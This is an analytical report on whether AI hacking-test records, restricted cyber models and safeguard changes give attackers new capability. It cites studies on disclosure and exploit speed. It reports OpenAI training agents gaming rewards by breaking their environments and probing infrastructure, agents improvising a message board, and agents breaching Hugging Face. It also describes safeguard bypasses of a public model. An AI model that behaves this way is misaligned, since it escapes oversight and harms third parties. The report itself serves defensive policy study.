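Developers justify restricted access as a head start for defenders, who can use the models to find and fix flaws before attackers look for them. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic called this an "asymmetric advantage". By then, it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws but had not yet fixed most of those in open-source software. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

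The alternatives to restricted access also carry risks. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to itself, the flaws would have remained for the next capable model to find. If it had released the model to everyone, attackers and defenders would have gotten access at the same time. Attackers can use a new flaw immediately, while defenders have to write, test and distribute a patch.

#### Every partner adds a way in

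David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the launch-day breach "was bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people at Glasswing's partners probably had access, and that each new partner made a leak more likely. Lindner also thought China must already have got in, but the only evidence he offered was that a Discord group had done so.

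The arithmetic supports his general point. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of everyone else. The chance of at least one leak among *n* people that year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, which is about 10% for 1,000 people and about 63% for 10,000. The rate is invented, but at any similar rate a programme that keeps growing will eventually leak.

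User limits, expiring keys and separate tiers reduce the harm from a leak by shortening it and restricting what the stolen login can do. OpenAI also lets security firms such as Accenture and CrowdStrike use its models on behalf of clients. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the security firm keeps the access, so many companies can benefit without each receiving a login. But a break-in at one of these firms could expose records about all of its clients.

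Partners' agents could also leak records themselves, as OpenAI's did in July. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards are riskier because people may misuse them and the models may misbehave. It advises customers to run these models in isolated environments, away from the open internet. It also "strongly" encourages a setting that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, but in August it did not require that setting.

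#### Large firms benefit first

Most of Glasswing's first named partners were very large companies, and Anthropic decided who could join. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A small software company had little chance of competing with them for access, even though attackers with a similar model could target it just as easily.

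Anthropic's defence is that a flaw in widely used software affects everyone who depends on it. A hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, even if the hospital has never used Mythos. This is a good reason to start with the companies that make such software. Starting with them does less to help an organisation with its own unusual systems, because none of the partners is looking for flaws in those systems.

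Both developers have put money towards smaller defenders. At the launch, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups, compared with $100 million in credits for Glasswing's participants. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source developers in August, paid in usage credits. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Credits pay for finding flaws, but volunteer maintainers still need time to fix them.

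Restricting access also makes the developers' claims harder to check. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* notes that Mythos Preview scored well ahead of the best public models in tests by the US government and academic researchers, so the evidence for its abilities doesn't come only from Anthropic. Outsiders have a harder time judging how much the partners' security improved, because the partners and Anthropic hold most of the evidence.

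#### Rivals catch up

The head start may also be short, since it lasts only until attackers can freely use a comparable model from any developer. By June, about two months after Glasswing began, OpenAI had a model that beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on a test of finding flaws, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. But OpenAI restricted that model too, so more defenders got a capable tool, but the public did not.

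Even a few months' head start can protect defenders if they use it to install patches. Suppose criminals get a model as good as Mythos Preview nine months after defenders do. A software maker that finds a flaw in the first month and releases a patch in the third gives its customers six months to update. The freight company from the earlier example is safe from that flaw if it updates in time. If it never updates, the head start may have left it worse off, because attackers can use the published patch to find the flaw.

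## Can a model update make a documented attack available to the public?

An attack record may describe an attack that only an expert or a restricted model can carry out. A newly released model can make that attack available to the public if it learned from attack records in training, is skilled enough to work from the description, or has weaker safeguards than the previous model.

The best evidence concerns models' skill. A public model can now do much of the work of building an attack from a security fix. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The group gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

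Developers have also described training that rewarded attacks, and safeguards that they later loosened. The claim that either has made a particular documented attack available to the public is still an inference.

### Attack records as training data

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that earned a reward.

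In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's work on imitating attackers, argues that any blog post, code repository or conference recording about a new technique can end up in a model. A few years ago, an inexperienced attacker had to read such research closely, build a lab and debug failures, which gave defenders time to respond. Fussell thinks models are shortening that delay. He expects researchers to start sharing their newest techniques only in vetted groups.

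Fussell doesn't estimate how much of the models' hacking skill comes from published attacks, and the models also learn from ordinary code. A single report in the pretraining data probably makes little difference. Developers collect that data well before they release the model, so a flaw named in the report will often have a patch by the time the model is released. But a model with a search tool can retrieve the report on the day it appears.

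Reinforcement learning is different because the model learns from its own attempts, including any attacks it carries out. OpenAI found examples when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. One agent, asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a flaw in the setup, reached the hidden library and copied it, and the training rewarded the result. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that didn't allow it. It took administrator control of its environment, changed the time and also earned a reward.

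This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident, and probing of the surrounding infrastructure also became more common in one of those runs. The agents that built July's message board came from a model that had trained while an earlier board was in use. OpenAI thinks improvised communication during training probably made the idea easier to find again. This is the closest documented case of a model learning from earlier attacks. However, the model was also becoming more capable as it trained, so the rewards may not explain the whole increase.

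OpenAI never meant to release that model, but its behavior could still reach a public one through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. OpenAI now plans to test the models it distills from and to filter AI-written training data more strictly. It hasn't reported a case of behavior spreading this way.

Even a public model that had learned such habits might rarely act on them. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. This is reassuring about models that misbehave during ordinary work, but less reassuring about users who deliberately ask for an attack.

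### Keeping attack records out of training

The simplest way to keep a document out of training is to add a marker string, or canary string, which is a unique run of characters. Developers who cooperate discard any file that contains it. Unlike the canary tokens that Dragos planted, a canary string doesn't raise an alarm. But if a finished model can complete the string, its training data probably included marked documents.

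Marker strings fail when a developer ignores them or when somebody copies the text without the string. A general marker also doesn't identify the kind of danger a document poses. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* proposes a standard string for each category of dangerous knowledge, or a written label that describes the danger. An institute could then mark its transcripts as offensive hacking. But an attacker could search the web for the same string.

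Most dangerous text carries no marker, so developers also use classifiers, AI systems that sort text into categories. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used one to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training models from scratch. On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering cut the models' advantage over random guessing by 33%, and the models kept their useful abilities.

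Filtering data before training has a more lasting effect than trying to erase knowledge afterwards. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that a few steps of further training can defeat current erasure methods. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained on filtered data withstood far more retraining, but could still use the missing information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. So filtering may weaken a model's general skill at attacks, but it does little to stop the model from using a report that is still online.

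Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), a team from AISI and academia, tested how long the effects of filtering training data last in biology models. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they trained models that learn patterns in protein sequences, much as chatbots learn patterns in text. They removed virus proteins from the training data of some models and compared those models with others of the same size trained on unfiltered data.

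The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on virus proteins and about as well on everything else. The gap on virus proteins grew with model size. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models' gains from the smallest size to the largest were only 36% of the unfiltered models' gains on virus proteins, compared with 99% on other proteins.

The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the missing sequences, which restored the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end AI chip and cost $47 to $79.

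This is only an analogy for hacking, because the researchers could look up which proteins came from viruses, but nobody has a comparable list of the text that teaches a model to attack computers. The low cost of retraining is still a concern for open-weight models, because anyone who has the parameters can retrain them. An attacker would also need the right data, which a large collection of stolen transcripts might supply but one leaked report probably wouldn't.

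Filtering also denies the knowledge to defenders, unless the developer trains a second model. Anthropic and the company AE Studio have tested a method meant to avoid this, called GRAM, which is described in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. GRAM adds a separate group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about hacking, only the hacking group changes. The developer can later delete that group from the public version and keep it for vetted users.

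In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested modular pretraining on four subjects, including cybersecurity. A single training run produced a model in which each subject could be kept or deleted, giving 16 possible combinations. Deleting a subject's group of parameters worked about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and was about as hard to reverse by retraining. In a separate test, the method performed about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

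Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The tests of GRAM measured how well the models predicted text, which is a weak guide to whether they could carry out an attack. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Hacking seems a likely example, because programmers need to recognise flaws in order to fix them.

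### From restricted preview to general release

Models with the abilities of Mythos Preview went from a restricted preview to general release in about nine weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Public access to the hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected partners | None |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to partners | Fable 5's classifiers send hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 |
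| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models after the US government applies export controls | None |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | A new classifier blocks more requests, including more harmless ones |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 | The safeguards intervene less often |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the public can use a model with this ability but is not supposed to be able to hack with it. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes a two-stage check in which one program screens the model's internal activity for signs of misuse and a classifier makes the final decision on anything the program flags.

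Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on its hacking tests with the classifiers on, although nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. Outside testers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and found none. AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial test.

Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls. It had learned that Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, which would mean the bypass gave the public nothing new.

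The exploit-writing ability that the classifiers are meant to block is a bigger concern. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. If the classifiers work, the public can't get Fable 5 to do the same. But anyone who could run an equally capable model without classifiers could use it to write such exploits.

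### How far behind are open-weight models?

GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability in October. Its score matched those of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a slightly shorter estimate of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks, the older GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and compared different models, so the two estimates don't show that the gap has widened since July.

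GLM-5.3 is not necessarily as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was just announcing six to seven months before Epoch AI's estimate. AISI counts the capability jumps in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it has measured, so a model could match the best models from March and still fall well short of those from April. AISI cautions that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

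The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which came out in July, was significantly weaker than the newest closed models. It beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages of the V8 exploit test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the attack tasks in that assessment. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that a long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, compared with $85 for closed models.

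A downloaded model is as hard to recall as any other copied file. In June, Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for every user because they all reached it through systems that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, removed the model from its site, existing copies would still work. People who have those copies can share them, remove the safeguards and run them where no developer can see the requests. Releasing a later version with better safeguards wouldn't change the older copies.

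As public models improve, vague attack records also become more useful to attackers. Suppose the institute that tested Heron had published only that it got in through a file-transfer server. Few readers could have repeated the attack at the time. A year later, a downloaded model might be able to find a similar flaw in another file-transfer product and write the exploit. An institute deciding what to publish should therefore consider the models the public is likely to have in a year, as well as the ones it has now.

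### When a developer changes the safeguards

A developer can also change what the public gets from a model without improving the model. Fable 5's classifiers are separate programs, and Anthropic can retrain them while the model stays the same. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, which it calls a "safety margin". Narrowing this margin makes the model more useful but also makes it more likely that a dangerous request will get through.

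In July, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming more often. In September, it loosened the safeguards with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer hacking-related interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the change as a 60% reduction in false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifier blocks by mistake.

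The difference in wording matters because a classifier can intervene less often if it wrongly blocks fewer harmless requests or if it misses more attacks. Neither figure measures how many harmful requests got through before and after the change.

Anthropic has given more detail about how it loosened the biology safeguards. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it says it rewrote its rules for blocked and allowed content, asked experts for feedback, retrained the classifier, and then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests. A similar process would make sense for hacking, but this account isn't evidence that Anthropic followed one there.

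Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the safeguards from before and after the July change and considered both extremely strong. Anthropic has promised to give government partners early access to the safeguards of its most advanced models, and to share any new safeguards it builds after a serious bypass. Anthropic and other companies are drafting a scale that scores a bypass on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much effort an attack still takes, and how easily others could find the technique.

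A new version can also differ in what the model itself will agree to do. Anthropic found in tests that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5, another recent model, to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. An attacker can easily claim to have permission, so such a change could matter even if the classifiers stayed the same.

Before releasing an update, developers could take the requests from their own records of earlier restricted tests, give them to the public version with its new safeguards, and check whether it helps with anything the old version blocked. They would have to vary the wording, because a classifier that recognises the original requests might still miss the same attack described differently.

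## Do attackers use published details, and how much do the details add?

Attackers use published details of software flaws, sometimes within half a day, but they don't exploit the great majority of public flaws. No public evidence links a criminal attack to an AI test record, so the closest comparison is what happens after someone publishes an ordinary flaw. A software maker usually releases the description of a flaw and the patch at about the same time, and an attacker can learn where the flaw is from either one, so it is hard to tell how much the description adds.

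Published details may also be less useful than they were, because an attacker with a capable model can now give it the patch and may have an exploit within hours.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before anyone discloses them. They used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. For each public flaw, they identified malicious files that exploited it, then searched the computers' download history for earlier copies. A copy from before the disclosure date meant attackers had used the flaw as a zero-day.

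The study found 18 flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, that attackers had already been using for an average of 312 days before disclosure. For 15 of the 18, those early attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

Part of that jump may come from how the researchers counted. They counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, which are different events in different datasets. The number of distinct malicious files also rose, by at least 183 times. Some of these were probably the same exploit in new packaging, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging could explain such a large rise. They thought it more likely that criminals were putting proven exploits into other malware.

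Even if the whole increase is real, it doesn't show that attackers learned from the published descriptions. Somebody already had a working exploit for each of these flaws before it was disclosed. An attacker with a secret exploit has a reason to use it sparingly, since each use could reveal it. Disclosure removes that reason, so the same attacker might then use it everywhere before people install the patch. The growth in attacks could also have led to the disclosures, because a flaw is more likely to be discovered when attacks on it are increasing.

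The case that matters most for AI testing is different, because a testing team may find a flaw that no attacker has found. One figure in the study comes closer to this case. Leaving out the zero-days, Bilge and Dumitras found that for 42% of the flaws attackers later used, the first exploit appeared in the data within 30 days of disclosure. A user who installed patches within a month at that time was therefore protected before the first recorded exploit for more than half of these flaws.

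### Does a published exploit make an attack more likely?

*Prioritization to Prediction*, a 2018 report from the security company Kenna Security and the research firm Cyentia Institute, found that attackers were about seven times as likely to exploit a flaw if exploit code for it was public.

Much of that difference could come from which flaws get a published exploit. Researchers like to write exploits for flaws that are serious, easy to trigger and present in popular software, and criminals prefer the same flaws. Some researchers also publish an exploit after hearing that attacks have begun. A public exploit also makes attacks easier to count, because security companies can use it to write detection rules.

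A clean test would publish exploits for a random half of a set of similar flaws and compare attacks on the two halves, but it would be unethical. Patches would also complicate the result, because attackers could use them to build exploits for the other half.

Attackers often manage without published exploits. *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) examined about 76,000 flaws from 2009 to 2018 and found evidence of attacks on 4,183 of them, or about 5.5%. Only about half of the attacked flaws had public exploit code. For the other 2,000 or so, attackers wrote their own exploits or got them privately.

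The security firm VulnCheck more recently put the share of flaws that attackers exploit even lower, at about 1.4%, according to a November 2026 report by the technology site Clubic. The two percentages come from different data, so the gap between them doesn't mean that attackers have become less active. Both reflect only attacks that somebody noticed.

Neither percentage is a good estimate of the risk from a leaked test record. Most recorded flaws are in obscure software, are hard to exploit, or give an attacker little. But a tester looking for dangerous flaws picks important software, and the record may include a working exploit. The low rates are more useful as a reason not to assume that attackers will use everything that becomes public.

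### How quickly attackers moved in 2026

Attackers who want to exploit a flaw can work from a written warning alone. On 8 April 2026, the maintainers of Marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code, disclosed a flaw that let strangers run commands on a server without logging in. The cloud security company Sysdig saw the first attack 9 hours and 41 minutes later. No exploit was public at the time. The attacker built one from the text of the warning and then stole login credentials in under three minutes.

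Marimo is a fairly specialised product. SecurityWeek's *Critical Marimo Flaw Exploited Hours After Public Disclosure* notes that it had about 20,000 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub. So at least one attacker was watching for flaws well beyond the most widely used software. Sysdig also reported that attackers had exploited a flaw in another tool, Langflow, within 20 hours of its disclosure, again without a public exploit.

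Two weeks after the Marimo attack, an attacker targeted LMDeploy, a program for running language models on a server. *LMDeploy CVE-2026-33626* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that the first known attempt came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the maintainers' warning appeared. It hit a honeypot, a decoy system that Sysdig runs to attract attackers. The warning, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026), had identified the faulty function and the missing check.

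All of these warnings named a flaw but didn't include a working exploit, which is the next level on the ladder of detail. Even without the exploit, Marimo's users had less than ten hours before attacks began. If an institute names a flaw and withholds the exploit, that probably won't protect anyone for long.

These are probably among the fastest cases, since security companies have more reason to publicise an attack after ten hours than one after ten weeks. A single attempt on a decoy is also weak evidence of how many real systems attackers reached. The speed doesn't prove that the attackers used AI either, and the one who broke into Marimo explored the system by hand.

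Another 2026 case involves Artifactory, the program through which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. On 28 August, JFrog patched a different flaw in it, which could let an outsider become an administrator. Four days later, the security company watchTowr began seeing attackers exploit that flaw on its decoys. According to The Stack, a public exploit already existed, and anyone could compare the code from before and after the patch.

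This flaw is not known to have been found in an AI test. JFrog did not say who found it, and OpenAI did not mention it in its technical report. Techzine's *Software targeted in Hugging Face attack exploited again* says that the attacks came from a small number of addresses, with no sign yet of large-scale scanning, and that it was unclear whether people or AI agents carried them out.

JFrog separately fixed the flaw that OpenAI's agents had used in July, and neither article mentions anyone else exploiting it. That is a little reassuring, but attacks can go unreported, and many organisations keep Artifactory off the public internet, so a decoy would not show attacks on those installations.

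The July incident could still have contributed to the September attacks through publicity. It made Artifactory famous for a few weeks, which may have led both researchers and criminals to look for other flaws in it. This would be an example of Bostrom's attention hazard. In that case, withholding the transcripts would not have helped, because people needed only the product's name to start looking.

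### Criminals and released hacking tools

A tool takes less effort to reuse than a description, and criminals have long adopted tools that defenders built. The best-known example is Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that authorised testers use to imitate attackers inside a customer's network. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals obtained copies, removed the licence checks and passed them around.

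In April 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare security group announced a court order against servers running unauthorised copies of the program. Microsoft said the ransomware families linked to these copies had been involved in more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. In June 2024, police in several countries flagged 690 internet addresses associated with criminal use of the program, and service providers took down 593 of them. Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% over two years.

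Vetting slowed the spread of Cobalt Strike less than the later takedowns did, which is a worrying precedent for restricted AI models. But criminals run copies of Cobalt Strike on their own servers, while a restricted model runs on its developer's servers. The precedent therefore applies more closely to a stolen harness, which criminals could also run themselves, than to a stolen login.

Cobalt Strike also shows that criminals will take a ready-made tool even when they have alternatives. Free programs that do similar work were available throughout, and some attackers switched to one of them, Sliver, when security companies got better at detecting Cobalt Strike. So the leaked copies probably saved criminals effort and gave them a more reliable product, without making a new kind of attack possible.

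HexStrike-AI more closely resembles the harnesses used in AI testing. This open-source framework, released in 2025, connects language models to more than 150 security tools. The security company Check Point reported in September 2025 that people on criminal forums were discussing HexStrike-AI within hours of the disclosure of new flaws in Citrix NetScaler, which many companies use to manage remote access. Some claimed to have used the framework to exploit those flaws, and some offered vulnerable servers for sale.

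Claims on a criminal forum are poor evidence of successful attacks, because sellers there have an incentive to exaggerate. The NCSC's November 2026 report is stronger evidence that attackers adopt public harnesses.

### Turning patches into exploits

Finding a flaw by comparing a program before and after a patch used to be slow. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that WannaCry came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

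Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much models speed this up by giving several Claude models 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. For each patch, the models received the source code change, the severity rating, and copies of the program from before and after the fix. They had no internet access and did not see the private bug report. The researchers also removed the test Mozilla's programmers had written to check the fix, so a real attacker might have more to work with.

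Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. It then wrote working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. Mozilla had published the source code of the fix for the first exploited flaw 18 days before it shipped the updated browser.

Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to compare the finished programs. Of 21 flaws that let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it, Mythos Preview triggered 18 and wrote complete exploits for eight. The exploit stage cost $15,700, or about $2,000 for each success. Microsoft had rated one of the eight "Exploitation Unlikely", a judgement that the researchers think reflects what human experts can do.

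The tests left out much of what a real attack requires. The Firefox exploits worked against one component on its own, without the full browser's protections, and the Windows exploits are useful only to someone who already has access to the machine. An attacker also has to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Even so, the costs give a rough estimate of what a leaked exploit is worth once a patch is out. If a criminal can already use a model as good as Mythos Preview, stealing a record containing one of these Windows exploits saves a few thousand dollars and some hours of waiting. If the record leaks a month after the patch, that criminal could have used the model to get the same exploit weeks earlier.

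A leak adds more for attackers who only have access to a weaker model. Anthropic's public model Opus 4.8, with its safeguards off, wrote exploits for two of the Firefox flaws and none of the Windows ones. Someone limited to that model would gain at least six working Firefox exploits and eight Windows exploits from a leak of Mythos Preview's results. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, so most criminals may be unable to produce the exploits from a restricted test when it ends, but able to reproduce them cheaply before the end of the following year.

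#### Flaws without a patch

If no patch exists, the attacker has no patched version to compare with the vulnerable one, and a record may save them the whole search. In one such search, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a flaw that had been there for 27 years. The runs cost just under $20,000 in total. The one that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

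A record that gives the flaw's location would let an attacker skip most of the other runs. Sending 20 agents to the right file would cost no more than $1,000 if each cost as much as the successful run. But the full search also produced several dozen other findings, so the saving would be worth less to an attacker who wanted any way into OpenBSD rather than this particular one.

Carlini and colleagues expect models to weaken any software protection that works by making an attack tedious, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly. Withholding details is this kind of protection. An attacker still has to search for the missing details, but the search takes less effort as models improve.

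### Does knowing where the flaw is help?

An experiment published in October 2026 tested the value of this kind of hint more directly and found no benefit for attackers. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) set up five vulnerable programs. Some contained real flaws that the researchers had reported privately and that had no public description or fix, so the models could not look up the answer. In one part of the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol attacked or repaired each program, with or without hints about where in the source code to look.

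The researchers could compare seven pairs of attacks. The hint raised the score in one pair, lowered it in two and made no difference in four. On average, it lowered the score by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hint helped in one of nine pairs of repairs and made no difference in the other eight.

Seven pairs are far too few to rule out a benefit. Some attack pairs also differed in their settings, which could have affected the scores. The attacks mostly failed with or without help, with an average score of 0.118 across 17 runs. Telling a model where the flaw is won't help it much if it can't build an exploit.

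This may explain why the OpenBSD search seems to support the opposite conclusion. Finding the flaw in a huge amount of code was the expensive part of that search, so knowing its location would have saved a lot. In the experiment by Heldt and colleagues, the hard part seems to have been the exploit. A stolen transcript showing a successful exploit step by step might have helped, but the researchers tested only location hints.

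They also found that patches sometimes fail to end an attack. In a separate set of contests, one AI agent repaired a program while another, which could read each repair, tried to break in again. In one contest they reviewed closely, the repair stopped the original exploit, but the attacking agent read the new code and found a way around it.

In 92 of 524 checks made after a defender had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still worked. Many of these checks were made before the defender had finished the repair, so finished patches may do better. Still, someone who knows the original attack has a good starting point for finding a variant. After the maker releases a patch, a testing team should try other versions of the attack against the patched program before treating the record as harmless.

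### Rebuilding a tool from its description

Some developers publish what a tool does but keep its code private, hoping to keep the tool from people who would misuse it. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains the concern that limits on who can use a tool may achieve little if an outsider can rebuild it from public information. AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether withholding the code works. They tested AI tools for biology, so the results apply to hacking tools only by analogy.

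Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, gave four coding agents 12 hours on one graphics processor to rebuild each of three published tools. The agents had no internet access, but they received the original training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's performance on one measure.

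The agents matched a closed-source tool for designing molecules whether they had the whole paper or only the abstract. On ProteinMPNN, a more complex tool that designs protein sequences, the whole paper helped somewhat:

| Coding agent | Molecule tool, abstract only | Molecule tool, full paper | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6% | 100.7% | 101.0% | 109.5% |
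| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8% | 99.5% | 82.1% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7% | 99.2% | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5% | 99.9% | 67.9% | 76.7% |

Each figure is the average of three attempts. On ProteinMPNN, the full paper added between 5 and 9 percentage points, though the scores for Kimi K3 and Qwen varied so much between attempts that their gains could be due to chance. An attempt cost about $13 for the molecule tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN. Scores above 100% mean the agent did better on the single measure it was optimising, which doesn't make its tool better overall.

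None of the agents clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to match it, but the agent had submitted a collection of known structures for its program to look up. Opus 5 averaged about 20% of the original's score with either document, so the longer description did not make up for the tool's difficulty.

Two of the tools may also have been familiar to the models already. The code for ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3 is public, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence that the agents had memorized parts of it. An abstract can prompt an agent to recall memorized code, so it may look more useful for these tools than it would for an unfamiliar one. The molecule tool is a better test because its code has never been public, although the paper could have been in a model's training data.

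A new hacking harness kept inside a testing institute would resemble the molecule tool, except that no paper about it would be online. If its design is simple, a one-paragraph description might be enough for an attacker with a good coding agent to rebuild it. The attacker could measure progress by running the rebuilt harness on public cyber ranges, just as the biology agents could measure theirs as they worked. The attacker would not need training data like the biology agents received, because the harness contains no trained model of its own.

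### Were the techniques in the transcripts new?

An attacker might also learn new techniques from a transcript. The Hugging Face break-in is a good case to check because the agents left so many files in public. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, by the security company Kaspersky, describes the methods as familiar and attributes the agents' success to speed and the ease of trial and error. An agent can try five hundred routes into a network where a human attacker might try five.

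Hugging Face's systems had blocked many of the agents' attempts over several days, but nobody acted on the warnings, and the agents kept trying until an attempt succeeded. They gained administrator access within 13 hours.

Kaspersky assessed the techniques, but the agents also used specific, previously unknown flaws. A new flaw exploited in a familiar way can do a lot of damage until the maker patches it. Kaspersky's assessment is therefore a reason to worry less about general descriptions of the attack, but it has little bearing on the exploits.

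### What a record saves an unskilled attacker

A transcript could save a beginner weeks of work even if it contains nothing new to an expert. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that attackers adopt a technology when it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. A good harness with tested instructions could offer most of these advantages to someone who would otherwise have to work out how to divide up an attack, which tools to connect and when to abandon a failing approach.

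Criminals value written instructions enough to produce their own. In 2021, a disgruntled associate of the Conti ransomware gang leaked the gang's manual for recruits. Researchers at Cisco Talos translated it and judged it detailed enough for amateurs to attack large companies. A transcript of a successful attack could serve as a similar manual, with the advantage that every command in it worked at least once.

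A capable model can now do much of what such a manual does, as Mythos Preview did for Anthropic engineers who had no security training. A leaked record therefore helps a beginner most when their model can follow the record but couldn't have produced it. Nobody has measured that gain. A testing institute could do so by giving a group of beginners the same model and cyber range, and giving half of them a real transcript from a similar network.

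Help with one part of an attack may also make little difference if another part is the bottleneck. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give the example of phishing. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, although many people had expected ChatGPT to cause a surge in fraudulent emails. Writing the emails was apparently never scammers' main obstacle. Models have since become much better at hacking, but the reasoning still applies to any single piece of help.

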